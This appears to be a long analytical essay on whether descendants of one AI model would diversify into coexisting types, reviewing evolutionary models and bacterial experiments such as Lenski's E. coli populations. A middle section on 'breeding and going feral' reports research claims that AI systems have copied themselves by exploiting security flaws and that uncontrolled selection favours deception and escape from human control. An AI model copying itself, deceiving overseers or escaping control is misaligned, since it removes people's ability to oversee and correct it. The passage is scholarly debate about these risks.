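The locking theorem limits how much the surviving programs can differ in fitness, but they can still differ in what they do. A locked coding program and a locked legal-drafting program that both had a fitness of exactly $f^*$ would keep their shares forever. Their coexistence would not be stable, though, because fitness in this model does not depend on which other programs are present. If an accident removed half the copies of the coding program, nothing would restore its share.

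Harris also considers programs whose fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and from deceiving the people who evaluate them. If the two traits vary independently, selection drives both to their maximum in the same programs. The same algebra applies if the traits are coding and drafting, so without a trade-off between them, selection favors an all-purpose program.

Harris lists interaction between lineages among the things his model leaves out. To put it back, suppose people reserve half of all computing power for coding and half for drafting, however many programs do each. If coders hold a share $q$ of the population and total computing power grows by a factor $m$ in each generation, their fitness is no longer fixed:

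$$f_{\text{coder}}=\frac{m}{2q},\qquad f_{\text{drafter}}=\frac{m}{2(1-q)}.$$

When coders make up 10 percent of the population, each has nine times the fitness of a drafter, and the shares are equal again one generation later. As long as coders design only coders and drafters only drafters, Harris's theorem would still hold within each half of the budget, so selection would produce the best coders and the best drafters instead of one winner. Both types would grow by the factor $m$ in the long run, so the lineage exponent could no longer indicate which type lasts, and invasion fitness would be the measure to use.

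Even in the original model, more than one type can remain after one lineage takes over. A takeover means that all surviving programs share an ancestor, and that ancestor's descendants may include both coders and drafters.

The model in Lo and Zhao's paper has the same gap. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and only individuals that chose the matching action reproduce. The fastest-growing lineage divides its members between the two actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. If one state occurs 70 percent of the time, a lineage that splits 70 to 30 outgrows one that splits 50 to 50 by a factor of about 1.09 per generation. A lineage that always takes the same action dies out the first time that action fails. Selection keeps both behaviours but only one inherited type, because each lineage's growth depends on its own behaviour and the state of the environment,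 not on other lineages.

### Different best models for different institutions

Mark Baciak and Thomas Cellucci, who work at the company Ekta Inc., and Deanna Falkowski of Georgetown University expect AI to split into many types. In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* they score each model on capability, institutional trust, affordability and compliance with national rules. A model's fitness in a given environment is a weighted sum of the four scores. In their example, a regulated European bank gives trust a weight of 0.35 and compliance 0.30, while a Silicon Valley startup gives capability 0.45 and affordability 0.30. If $\theta^*(\varepsilon)$ is the best model for environment $\varepsilon$ and $\mathbf{w}(\varepsilon)$ is its set of weights, their proposition is that

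$$\|\theta^*(\varepsilon_1)-\theta^*(\varepsilon_2)\|\ \ge\ \kappa\,\|\mathbf{w}(\varepsilon_1)-\mathbf{w}(\varepsilon_2)\|,\qquad \kappa>0.$$

The more the weights differ, the further apart the best models must be. *The Institutional Scaling Law* (2026), the companion paper with the derivations, concludes that differences between environments fragment the AI ecosystem.

The inequality can't hold in general, because a model that scores highest on all four counts is the best one everywhere, whatever the weights. The framework avoids this by assuming that capability rises with a model's size while trust and affordability fall. The best size is then about 140 billion parameters for the startup, 45 billion for the regulated European institution and 23 billion for an emerging economy with little money. These figures illustrate the formula, and Baciak and colleagues leave it to later work to measure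 the weights and how fast trust actually declines.

Even if the trade-off is real, two different optima don't guarantee two types in a shared market. Suppose the bank and the startup each value the model that suits them best at 80 and a compromise between the two at 78, and that any model costs $C$ to develop and maintain. If prices just cover costs, a specialist leaves its one customer with a net benefit of $80-C$, while the compromise splits its cost between both customers and leaves each with $78-C/2$. Both customers therefore choose the compromise when $C$ is more than 4. When $C$ is less than 4, each is better off with its own specialist, and the two types coexist. Descendants of one base model share most of their development cost, so they could fall below this threshold more easily than models trained from scratch. A world with a single lineage might therefore have more specialists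 than a world where every specialist needs its own base model.

Baciak and colleagues compare the process to allopatric speciation, in which a geographic barrier separates two populations and they evolve apart. But a barrier and a difference in what customers want are separate causes. A country that bans foreign models can keep a domestic one in use even if its customers want the same things as everyone else, and that model may disappear when the ban ends. If customers do want different things, both models should survive in an open market. Sales in countries that already shut out foreign models don't distinguish between the two cases.

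The same paper also predicts that teams of small specialised models will beat large general ones. In its example, three models totalling 12 billion parameters have a fitness of 0.82, against 0.46 for a general model with 400 billion. But the paper assumes that teamwork helps, because its formula multiplies a team's fitness by a factor that can never be less than one. Specialists in such a team would also last for a different reason than lunch counters and dinner restaurants do. They would be parts of one product, and each would last as long as whoever assembles the product finds a use for it.

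### Breeding and going feral

Researchers dispute whether evolutionary theory applies to AI. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between companies exposes AI systems to natural selection and will make them selfish. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets the minimal conditions for natural selection (variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success), yet has often produced meek and obedient animals. For them the important question is who controls reproduction. An animal is domesticated if people decide which individuals breed, and it goes feral when it escapes that control. By this standard AI models are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be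 lethal.

*Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, makes nearly the same distinction. It separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception.

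The distinction both sides draw in arguing about whether AI will become dangerous also affects how many types to expect. A single breeder can keep as many types as it likes. It can maintain a specialist that would lose in open competition, restore an extinct one from a stored weight file or forbid variants altogether. It could also imitate negative frequency dependence by guaranteeing every type a minimum share of the computing power. A type that recovers from rarity only because of that guarantee would lose its protection if the breeder changed its mind, so its survival would not be good evidence that the types can coexist without help.

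The outcome is harder to control when there are many breeders. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes an objection from Müller and colleagues that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Users, hobbyists and competitors therefore all help shape which variants succeed, which they say "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders with different wishes, who took dogs in many directions. He thinks such differences among breeders make AI less likely to converge on one type.

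The dog comparison probably overstates the case for diversity. No dog can be both a good greyhound and a good terrier, but one general model may satisfy thousands of breeders at once. The number of breeders also matters less than how much their wishes differ. But domestication does not prevent branching. Boudry and Friederich themselves write that human intentions do not change the basic process of selection. The market for coding and drafting could split in the same way even if every customer were a human with a clear purpose.

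Boudry and Friederich add that developers share improvements across lineages, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens natural selection. The effect on diversification depends on what developers share. A general improvement given to both specialists helps preserve both types, as in the earlier example, but a method that gives coders the skills of drafters removes the reason to have two types.

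An ecosystem scenario comes closest to what the theory of branching describes, because each replicator's growth would depend directly on the others present. It would probably also favour types that no breeder would choose. A parasite that lives on computing power obtained by other programs would lose its supply if it replaced them completely, so host and parasite could coexist. Human attempts at control might add to the diversity. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the argument from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistance. If defenders concentrated on whichever strain was most common, rare strains would have an advantage, and several strains could persist.

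The main disagreement is over how near such a scenario is. Boudry made his case in a commentary in *PNAS*, which had published *Evolvable AI*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make two main points in *Reply to Boudry*. First, breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Second, AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but say that self-copying makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by outward traits for thousands of years without understanding their genes. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

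Copying alone would not produce several types, because selection cannot act on identical copies. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators have no measurable threshold for when a system is evolvable enough to need replication controls.

Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", in the words of the institute's summary. Under such control, policy would determine the number of types, and whoever held the control would have one of the powers Bostrom ascribes to a singleton.

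## Experiment: the two coexisting types in Lenski's E. coli populations

In Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, researchers control the food and the timetable but do not choose which bacteria reproduce. Lenski's group founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain in 1988. Once a day, a researcher moves 1 percent of each population into fresh medium with a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold before the food runs out. This growth takes between six and seven generations. Barrick (2025) reports more than 12,000 daily transfers over 36 years, and Lenski, in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, gives the total as 75,000 generations.

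The design seems to rule out coexistence. The researchers intended glucose to be the only food, and they supply very little of it. The cultures are well mixed, so conditions are the same throughout, and the daily sample is random. By Hardin's exclusion principle, the type that multiplies fastest under this routine should replace all the others.

### The small and large colonies

By generation 6,500, less than three years into the experiment, one of the twelve populations, called Ara-2, had split into two types. One type, named L, formed large colonies on agar plates, and the other, named S, formed small ones. Biologists call such types ecotypes, meaning genetically distinct groups within a species that each have their own niche.

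S and L are separate lineages that have coexisted for more than 50,000 generations, according to *Metabolic modelling in a dynamic evolutionary framework predicts adaptive diversification of bacteria* (Großkopf, Consuegra and colleagues, 2016). Finding small colonies year after year does not prove that a small-colony lineage has lasted, because L could have kept producing new S types that soon died out. *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XIII* investigated that possibility by comparing mobile pieces of DNA in the two types' genomes.

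Daniel Rozen and Lenski showed in 2000 that each type gains on the other when rare, so the pair passes the test of mutual invasibility. According to *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023), Rozen and Lenski also found that L grew about 20 percent faster than S in fresh glucose medium, but S did better once the glucose was gone. They then tested S in medium that L had used, and traced S's advantage to nutrients L left behind.

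Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the mixing experiment with fluorescent bacteria, which let them count the two types separately. They started cultures with L and S cells in ratios of 10:1, 1:1, and 1:10. All the cultures reached a stable mixture within several days.

### One day in the culture

Großkopf and colleagues measured glucose and acetate hourly in separate cultures of the ancestor, an L clone and an S clone from generation 6,500. They supplied ten times the usual glucose to get more accurate readings. The L clone finished its glucose within 5 hours and released acetate, which *E. coli* excretes when it breaks glucose down only partway. At hour 9 it had barely begun to consume the acetate. The S clone took 6 hours to finish its glucose and also released acetate, but then switched to the acetate and had used it up by hour 9.

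Ecologists call it cross-feeding when one type lives on substances that another releases. At the normal glucose concentration, a culture of L leaves only about 50 micromoles of acetate per litre, which contains about 12 percent of the carbon in the glucose supplied.

A simplified calculation shows how so little food can keep the two types in balance. Growing 20 percent faster gives L about one extra doubling before the glucose runs out, so the ratio of L to S doubles. Suppose that for every 100 cells alive when the glucose runs out, the acetate supports the growth of 12 more, all of them S.

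| S's share at the start of the day | After the glucose | After the acetate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 13% |
| 21% | 12% | 21% |
| 60% | 43% | 49% |

When S is rare, the few S cells share all the acetate, and each gains more from it than it loses on glucose. As S becomes more common, each S cell's share shrinks until it no longer makes up for the loss. With these numbers, the mixture settles at 21 percent S. The real effect should be stronger than in the table, because a culture with fewer L cells also contains less acetate.

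L's own growth thus raised the number of limiting factors from one to two, without any change in what the researchers supplied. For an AI lineage, counting today's markets could therefore underestimate how many types might coexist later, since a dominant model may create new kinds of work. For example, if a model writes software very quickly, somebody has to find the faults in it. But that model might also be the best at finding them, and then no second type would be needed.

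### Two trade-offs that hold the pair together

The bacteria face the same difficulty. A strain that grew fast without wasting acetate, or that started eating its acetate at once, would beat both S and L, just as the all-day kitchen beat the counters and the restaurants. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the absence of such a strain to two separate constraints on the cell's chemistry. The first links growth to waste:

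$$j_{\text{ace}}\ \ge\ \alpha\,(\lambda-\lambda_0)\,\theta(\lambda-\lambda_0).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a strain's growth rate on glucose, $j_{\text{ace}}$ is the rate at which it releases acetate, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The function $\theta$ is 0 below the threshold $\lambda_0$ and 1 above it. A strain that grows more slowly than $\lambda_0$ need not release any acetate, but above the threshold the minimum release rises in proportion to how far $\lambda$ exceeds $\lambda_0$. This happens because a cell needs less protein per unit of energy to break glucose down partway than to break it down completely, and it can use the protein it saves to grow faster.

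The other constraint links growth to the delay in changing foods:

$$T_{\text{lag}}\ \ge\ \frac{\beta}{\lambda_C-\lambda}.$$

$T_{\text{lag}}$ is how long a cell goes without growing after the glucose runs out and before it can grow on acetate, and $\beta$ is another positive constant. At the critical growth rate $\lambda_C$, the delay becomes infinite. A strain growing at 90 percent of the critical rate takes at least five times as long to switch as one growing at 50 percent. To live on acetate, a cell has to reverse the flow through the pathway it uses to break down glucose, but some reactions in that pathway are effectively irreversible.

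L and S fit both constraints. L grew faster on glucose, released acetate at a higher rate and took longer to switch. The evidence for the delay is weaker than the evidence for the acetate, because Mukherjee and colleagues measured the delay in two small cultures of each type and had to add extra acetate to see it clearly. They also took the constants in the equations from a different strain of *E. coli*, so the model is more reliable for the general pattern than for exact growth rates in Lenski's populations.

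According to Huang and colleagues, L and S coexist because L cannot avoid producing food that it is slow to use. S also survives starvation better than L, and faster growth generally makes bacteria worse at surviving starvation. That trade-off alone would not maintain both types, because one strain with the best compromise between growth and survival would take over.

#### Simulations of the daily routine

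Mukherjee and colleagues built both constraints into a simulation with the same hundredfold dilution every 24 hours. Two strains that both grew more slowly than $\lambda_0$ never coexisted, because neither released acetate. At higher growth rates, coexistence was common. Selection in the experiment favoured faster growth from the start, so it pushed the populations towards growth rates at which they could split. In Chaparro-Pedraza and Bank's model, too, a general improvement in reproduction created the conditions for a split.

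Mukherjee and colleagues then added a third strain. If it was clearly different from the other two, one of the three always died out. After each extinction, the simulation introduced a new strain with a random growth rate. They ran this procedure 10,000 times from random starting points, each time for 50,000 simulated days, about four times as long as the real experiment has lasted. Every run ended near the same pair of growth rates, with one strain close to the critical rate and the other only somewhat above the threshold for releasing acetate.

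If the constraints hold, this result suggests that evolution tends to produce the pair, rather than that it arose by accident. The simulation could not test the constraints, because it placed every strain exactly on both limits. Großkopf and colleagues also assumed a trade-off in their simulations of the experiment. They gave each virtual bacterium a fixed total capacity for taking in oxygen and 14 kinds of food, so it could take in more of one only by taking in less of the others. In a typical run, more than 90,000 variants appeared, and the population split into a glucose specialist and an acetate specialist after about 2,000 generations.

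Mukherjee and colleagues point out that no strain has overcome either trade-off and ended the coexistence, despite thousands of generations of further evolution. This is better evidence that the constraints are hard to escape. But evolution could only make small changes to an existing cell, while AI developers can redesign a whole system and deliberately look for ways around trade-offs. A constraint that has lasted for decades in *E. coli* is therefore weak evidence that a constraint on AI models would last.

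#### Ending the coexistence

If the explanation is right, changing the food should stop the two types from coexisting. Mukherjee and colleagues divided cultures of coexisting S and L among three kinds of medium.

- In the usual glucose medium, both types persisted.
- In glucose medium with a large amount of added acetate, L quickly disappeared. S no longer depended on L for its acetate, and the advantage of switching early outweighed L's advantage on glucose.
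- In medium with glycerol instead of glucose, L also disappeared. *E. coli* releases no acetate when it grows on glycerol.

The acetate test is more informative than the glycerol test. The added dose was about a hundred times what L normally leaves, and it eliminated L even though glucose was still present. On glycerol, the acetate was missing and L had also become the slower grower, so L would probably have lost whatever the role of acetate. The glycerol test therefore shows that the coexistence depends on the food supply, but not why.

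The acetate result also shows that a richer environment can support fewer types. Both foods were still present, but their proportions no longer let each type recover when it was rare. For AI models, a large increase in demand for one kind of work could likewise eliminate a type that depended on a balance between two kinds.

### Specialists that keep both abilities

S and L can both grow on glucose and acetate, unlike the coders and drafters in the two-market example, who eventually lost all skill in each other's work. Großkopf and colleagues tested clones from different points in the experiment and found that the gap between the types had widened. Later S clones typically grew faster on acetate and more slowly on glucose than earlier ones, while L kept improving on glucose. But after 50,000 generations L could still grow weakly on acetate, about as well as the ancestor, whereas the glucose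 specialist in their simulation had lost that ability completely.

The two types have not always grown more separate. L has also come to compete for some of the foods that S uses, although when clones of the two types come from the same generation, each still generally becomes more common when it is rare.

Two types can coexist without either losing an ability, as S and L do, if each is quicker or more efficient at a different time. This answers the objection that fine-tuned AI models may keep too many of their parent's abilities to split into coexisting types.

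Bacteria, however, take hours out of a 24-hour day to switch from one food to the other, while a language model can draft a contract immediately after writing code. A closer parallel might be the weeks a developer needs to retrain a model for a new kind of work. A lineage that adapted sooner could earn most of the money while its rivals were retraining, but it would coexist with them only if the opportunity kept returning and if adapting quickly made it worse at the established work.

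### Three mutations that founded S

*Epistasis and allele specificity in the emergence of a stable polymorphism* (2014) identified three mutations in the S lineage that together were enough to let it invade and then coexist with the other lineage. The researchers found them by sequencing genomes and reconstructing the lineage's history. All three affected regulatory genes, which control the activity of other genes. S's ancestor could already eat acetate, so S could evolve by regulating its existing abilities differently, without a new gene for eating acetate.

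In this respect S resembles a fine-tuned model. The three mutations still changed the cell's metabolism substantially, and Großkopf and colleagues found that genes involved in growing on acetate were much more active in S than in L.

The specific mutations also mattered. Other versions of the same genes would not necessarily have worked, because the effect of each mutation depended on the others, which biologists call epistasis. Großkopf and colleagues suggest that epistasis may explain why other populations did not develop an equally persistent pair. Those populations may also have had a niche for an acetate specialist, but filling it required a particular combination of mutations.

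This obstacle is probably smaller for AI models, because fine-tuning can make many changes at once. If the right combination of changes is hard to find, the descendants of a single base model may leave some niches empty for a while, but that delay would be weak evidence about whether a specialist could survive there once made.

### How often the other populations split

Ara-2 could have been an exception. To find out, biologists needed to look for lasting splits in populations whose colonies showed no visible sign of one. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced DNA from all twelve populations at intervals of 500 generations. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports that they found nine populations had evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations.

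Sequencing reveals such a split through mutations whose share of the whole population levels off below 100 percent. In a population with one type, a successful mutation spreads until every cell carries it. If two types coexist, a mutation can spread through all of one type and none of the other. In the split populations, each lineage kept accumulating mutations in this way without displacing the other.

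Two groups of bacteria can also coexist for a while because they are almost equally fit. Each keeps acquiring improvements, so neither gets far enough ahead to displace the other. Li and Barton (2024), in *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, doubt that this explains the splits that Good and colleagues found. Some of those splits lasted for more than 10,000 generations, while mutations spread through each lineage in far less time. If the lineages had coexisted only by chance, one should have displaced the other after acquiring a large improvement. Li and Barton therefore think the lineages probably occupy different niches.

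Li and Barton reanalyzed the data with a different method. Mutations carried by the same lineage rise and fall in frequency together, while those carried by rival lineages move in opposite directions, so the method can sort mutations into groups without assuming a number of lineages in advance. The results closely matched those of Good and colleagues in seven of the twelve populations and differed substantially in two. In the remaining three, Li and Barton found signs of competing lineages where the earlier analysis had found none.

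Those three populations, added to the nine, do not show that every population split into stable types. In one of the three, branches of a single dominant lineage competed around generation 42,000 and again during the last 5,000 generations. In another, the signal is faint. The method can detect competition, but not whether a lineage would recover if it became rare.

Researchers have shown that in detail only for Ara-2. Großkopf and colleagues note that some other populations show signs of negative frequency dependence, deep genetic divisions or both. Huang and colleagues add that mutations recur across many of the coexisting lineages, which suggests similar mechanisms. They also note that hardly anyone has studied how those lineages live. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) report that at least three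 lineages coexisted in the population Ara-3 for more than 10,000 generations before one of them evolved the ability to live on citrate.

*Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* puts the average time for the splits to appear at about 16,000 generations, or between six and seven years of daily transfers. No split appeared in that study's own experiment, which ran for about 3,000 generations. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* questions whether evolution in the laboratory generally produces stable coexistence. The yeast populations may have needed more time, or yeast may lack the trade-offs that let S and L coexist.

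### Conditions that AI models may not share

#### A regular daily cycle

The experiment gives the bacteria fresh glucose every morning and leaves them with acetate later in the day. In *Beware batch culture*, Rocabert, Knibbe and colleagues (2017) tested how much coexistence depends on this daily cycle by simulating organisms whose genes and metabolism could both evolve. Under regular daily transfers, some populations split into two lasting types, one living on the supplied food and the other on by-products. When food flowed in continuously, cross-feeding still appeared, but a fitter mutant eventually took over, even in populations that began with two established types.

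Experiments on bacteria in continuous culture have not yet confirmed that prediction. Rocabert and colleagues cite experiments in which cross-feeding lasted for hundreds of generations, but none ran for more than 1,900, so a takeover might have come later. If the prediction is right, both the timing and the variety of demand matter for AI models. Requests for coding and drafting arrive together all day, which is more like a continuous supply of food than one daily feeding. Types that depend on taking turns would be harder to sustain in such a market, though types with separate customers would not need to take turns.

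#### No exchange of genes

The bacteria in Lenski's experiment do not exchange genes, so S cannot acquire an improvement that arises in L. Bacteria elsewhere can, which may affect whether a split lasts. *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* followed *E. coli* that had colonised the guts of mice. Where the colonisers lived without a resident strain of *E. coli*, new ecotypes formed and lasted for more than 6,000 generations. Where they lived alongside one, improved variants repeatedly swept through the population, and some of these sweeps involved genes acquired from other bacteria. The resident strain changed the competition as well as the supply of genes, so the comparison does not show that gene exchange alone prevented a lasting split.

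S and L never underwent anything like the merging and distillation that AI developers use to combine models. Their long coexistence therefore can't show that AI specialists would stay separate when developers have strong reasons to combine them.

#### A single by-product and no manager

Only acetate connects the best-understood pair, and the researchers could eliminate one partner by adding more acetate. A pair of AI models that depended on one by-product would be just as vulnerable. If the dominant model stopped producing the work its partner depended on, or learned to do that work itself, the partner would lose its niche.

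S and L coexist without either type managing the other or anyone protecting S. The strongest reason to expect lasting types among the descendants of one AI model is that selection can produce and maintain them without a plan. But S and L depend on the people who feed them. Mukherjee and colleagues changed the medium in their own cultures and quickly ended a form of coexistence that had lasted tens of thousands of generations in Lenski's. A company or government that controlled the computing power of a whole AI lineage could likewise end the coexistence of types that no competitor had managed to displace.

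## Experiment and field observation: adaptive radiation from one ancestor

Lenski's bacteria had to create their second niche by releasing acetate, and most of the splits took thousands of generations to appear. When several niches are empty from the start, one ancestor can split within days. Adaptive radiation is this rapid diversification of one ancestor into several types suited to different niches. *The Repeatability of Adaptive Radiation During Long-Term Experimental Evolution of Escherichia coli* (Saxer, Doebeli and Travisano, 2010) describes the usual explanation, which begins with ecological opportunity, meaning niches that are empty or underused. Competition for the ancestor's food favours any variant that can live on something else, and a trade-off stops that variant from taking over the ancestor's niche as well.

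A base model that has displaced every rival might have a great deal of ecological opportunity or hardly any. Its rivals' former customers still need a model, but the base model may already serve them too well to leave room for new types.

### Still flasks and shaken flasks

In *Adaptive radiation in a heterogeneous environment*, Rainey and Travisano (1998) grew populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that lives on plants, from single cells in small vials of broth. They left some vials still and shook others, keeping all other conditions the same. In a still vial, the broth runs short of oxygen while the surface stays rich in it, so one vial contains several niches. Shaking mixes the broth and removes these differences.

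Within three days the still populations had split into three main types. The smooth type resembles the ancestor and lives in the broth. Cells of the wrinkly spreader stick together in a mat at the surface, where they get oxygen from the air and food from below. Later work described in *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* found that the fuzzy spreader, which had seemed to live at the bottom, forms rafts at the surface that repeatedly sink and form again. The shaken populations produced no new types.

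Rainey and Travisano then let ten populations diversify for a week and used each to start two new cultures, one still and one shaken. The still cultures stayed diverse for the next two weeks, but the shaken ones quickly lost most of their diversity. When shaken cultures stood still again, the diversity came back, either because new mutations arose or because a few cells of the lost types had survived.

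Niches for AI models can also depend on physical conditions. A phone with no network connection can run only a small model, so small models have a niche wherever connections are unreliable. If every phone had a fast link to a data centre, that niche could disappear even if people still asked for the same things.

To find out what kept the types together, Rainey and Travisano introduced each type into a population of each other type, at about one cell in a hundred. The rare type became more common in five of the six combinations. The wrinkly spreader, for example, does well until its mat grows too heavy and sinks. The exception was the fuzzy spreader, which could not invade a population of wrinkly spreaders. By the test of mutual invasibility, those two types cannot coexist as a pair, yet both were present in every vial. Rainey and Travisano suggest that the fuzzy spreader persists because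 of the balance between the other two. Testing AI models two at a time could similarly miss a type that survives only when a third is present.

All the vials produced the same three main types, though the minor variants differed. In vials a hundredth of the size, the results were much less predictable, which Rainey and Travisano attribute partly to the smaller number of mutants. In *Complex Ecotype Dynamics Evolve in Response to Fluctuating Resources*, Behringer, Ho and colleagues (2022) followed 32 populations of *E. coli* for 900 days and found that coexisting types lasted longer in populations whose mutation rate was about 150 times higher. An AI lineage with thousands of independent developers would also have a large supply of variants, if they don't all make the same changes.

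### Niches that already have an occupant

In *Niche Occupation Limits Adaptive Radiation in Experimental Microcosms*, Brockhurst, Colegrave and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when specialists are already present. They assembled 63 communities from smooth, wrinkly and fuzzy types, and left six vials without residents. They then added the undiversified ancestor to every vial. Where there were residents, they outnumbered the ancestor a hundred to one. After three days, the researchers counted the new types the ancestor had produced.

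The ancestor gave rise to new wrinkly spreaders in 30 of the 36 vials that had no resident wrinkly spreader, and in none of the 33 that had one. A single resident type blocked the niche as effectively as several. Vials without residents ended with 5.3 types on average, compared with 2.3 in vials that began with one resident wrinkly spreader. An early specialist therefore reduced total diversity, because it prevented other types from evolving and did not itself diversify in the time available.

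Resident smooth types, which resemble the ancestor, had no clear effect on whether wrinkly spreaders evolved. Similarly, a dominant general AI model that does a job moderately well may leave room for a specialist, whereas a good specialist already in place may shut out later ones. But the bacterial newcomers were very rare and had only three days, and Brockhurst and colleagues warn that a longer experiment might have turned out differently.

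Small differences in timing also mattered. Fukami and colleagues (2007) found that a wrinkly spreader suppressed the radiation of a smooth population when it arrived before that population or six hours after it.

A competitor from another species can have the same effect. In *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens*, Howells, Sezmis and colleagues (2025) kept *E. coli* and *P. fluorescens* in still tubes for eight weeks, separately and together. *E. coli* evolved a second colony type in all five tubes where it grew alone, but in none of those it shared with *P. fluorescens*. *P. fluorescens* split into smooth and wrinkly types whether or not *E. coli* was present. If AI lineages resembled *E. coli* in this respect, a lineage's descendants would be more likely to split once it had displaced its outside competitors.

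#### With and without a resident in the mouse gut

The experiment with *E. coli* in mouse guts followed such competition for more than a year. *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* describes how researchers gave nine mice an antibiotic for a day and then a new strain of *E. coli*. The strain settled in seven mice, where it went through about 15 generations a day. Three of the seven also had a resident strain of *E. coli*.

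Only one of the four mice without a resident, D2, clearly showed lasting coexistence. No mutation spread through its whole invading population in about 6,540 generations. One mutation reached 85 percent within two months but never rose much higher. Two other mice showed signs of coexisting types, but these did not last, and the researchers followed the fourth population for too short a time to classify it.

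Sweeps were common in the mice with a resident, and one mouse had 22 in just over 7,000 generations. In all three of these mice, viruses carried genes from the resident into the invader. In one, the invader also picked up plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other.

The resident may have prevented coexistence by eating the food that would have supported a second type. In D2, mutations that disabled the gene *dgoR* helped the bacteria when the mutants were rare and harmed them when the mutants were common. These mutations affect how well the bacteria use galactonate, a nutrient that the resident also eats. The researchers put equal numbers of mutant and ordinary invaders into six more mice, three of which had the resident. The mutants fell to about 10 percent of the invaders in the mice without the resident, and to a very low level in the mice with it.

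That test links the loss of one niche directly to the resident, although it doesn't explain all the sweeps. A world with only one AI lineage is more like the mice without a resident, and even in those four mice, lasting coexistence was uncommon.

### Fast and slow switchers

Michael Doebeli's group grew *E. coli* on both glucose and acetate in well-mixed cultures renewed daily. The populations split into slow switchers (SS), which resemble L in Lenski's experiment, and fast switchers (FS), which resemble S and switch to acetate sooner.

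These cultures come close to an experimental test of branching theory. In *Experimental evidence for sympatric ecological diversification due to frequency-dependent competition*, Friesen, Saxer and colleagues (2004) used adaptive dynamics to model the switch from one food to the other and concluded that branching was a plausible explanation for the split.

Herron and Doebeli (2013), in *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli*, reconstructed how it happened in three populations. They sequenced 12 individual strains, and samples of the whole populations from 16 dates over about 1,230 generations. All three populations went through nearly the same sequence:

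1. Mutations that probably improved growth on glucose spread in the SS lineage. By generation 342 they were present in more than 65 percent of each population.
2. More acetate was then probably left over later in the day, and mutations that affect the use of acetate and glucose spread in the FS lineage.
3. Several new mutations in one gene, *nadR*, appeared in the SS lineage.
4. More mutations spread in the FS lineage.

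No mutation spread through an entire population. Of the 45 mutations in the sequenced strains, 21 affected the same gene, or the same part of a gene, as a mutation in the same type from another population. The parallels were closer among the SS strains, which stayed more like the ancestor, than among the FS strains. All six SS strains had mutations in the same three places, although SS had arisen four separate times. No gene had mutated in the FS strains of all three populations. Similar specialists therefore evolved through different genetic changes, and two AI developers might also produce similar specialists through quite different changes to the weights.

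The alternating waves suggest that each type changed the conditions for the other, but they could also have arisen if several equally good variants had slowed each other's spread for a time. Herron and Doebeli think such interference explains some of the changes within each type but not the coexistence of FS and SS, since earlier experiments had shown that each type does better when rare. Three populations were too few to test the order of the waves statistically. The split also involved a few mutations with large effects, whereas branching theory usually assumes many small steps. This makes the result more relevant to AI models, because developers often change them a great deal at once.

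A specialist can lose its ancestor's capacity to diversify. Tyerman and Doebeli (2010) started new populations from each type in *Variation in the propensity to diversify in experimental populations of Escherichia coli*. Slow switchers could produce both types again, but fast switchers never did. Buckling, Wills and Colegrave found in *Adaptation limits diversification of experimental bacterial populations* that the most common types of *P. fluorescens* became fitter over time and much less able to diversify. AI developers can easily avoid this problem by starting again from a stored copy of the base model.

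### How often populations split

Other experiments used a chemostat, a vessel where fresh medium flows in continuously while old culture flows out. San Roman and Wagner (2020), in *Acetate and glycerol are not uniquely suited for the evolution of cross-feeding*, report that coexisting types evolved in 11 of 15 chemostat populations of *E. coli* fed only glucose, and lasted for hundreds of generations. In the population that biologists have studied most closely, some strains lived partly on acetate or glycerol that another strain released. A split can therefore begin without a daily cycle of feeding and hunger, even if such a cycle helps the types to last.

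*Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports a much lower rate in the largest count, where 10 percent of 1,000 yeast populations in still cultures evolved stable, coexisting types. One type stuck to the wall of the container and the other grew at the bottom.

| Populations | Split | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, glucose and acetate | 12 of 12 | Saxer and colleagues |
| *E. coli*, still tubes | 5 of 5 | Howells and colleagues |
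| *E. coli*, still tubes shared with *P. fluorescens* | 0 of 5 | Howells and colleagues |
| *E. coli*, chemostat with glucose | 11 of 15 | San Roman and Wagner |
| *E. coli*, Lenski's experiment | 9 of 12 | Good and colleagues |
| Yeast, still cultures | about 100 of 1,000 | *Microbial Experimental Evolution* |

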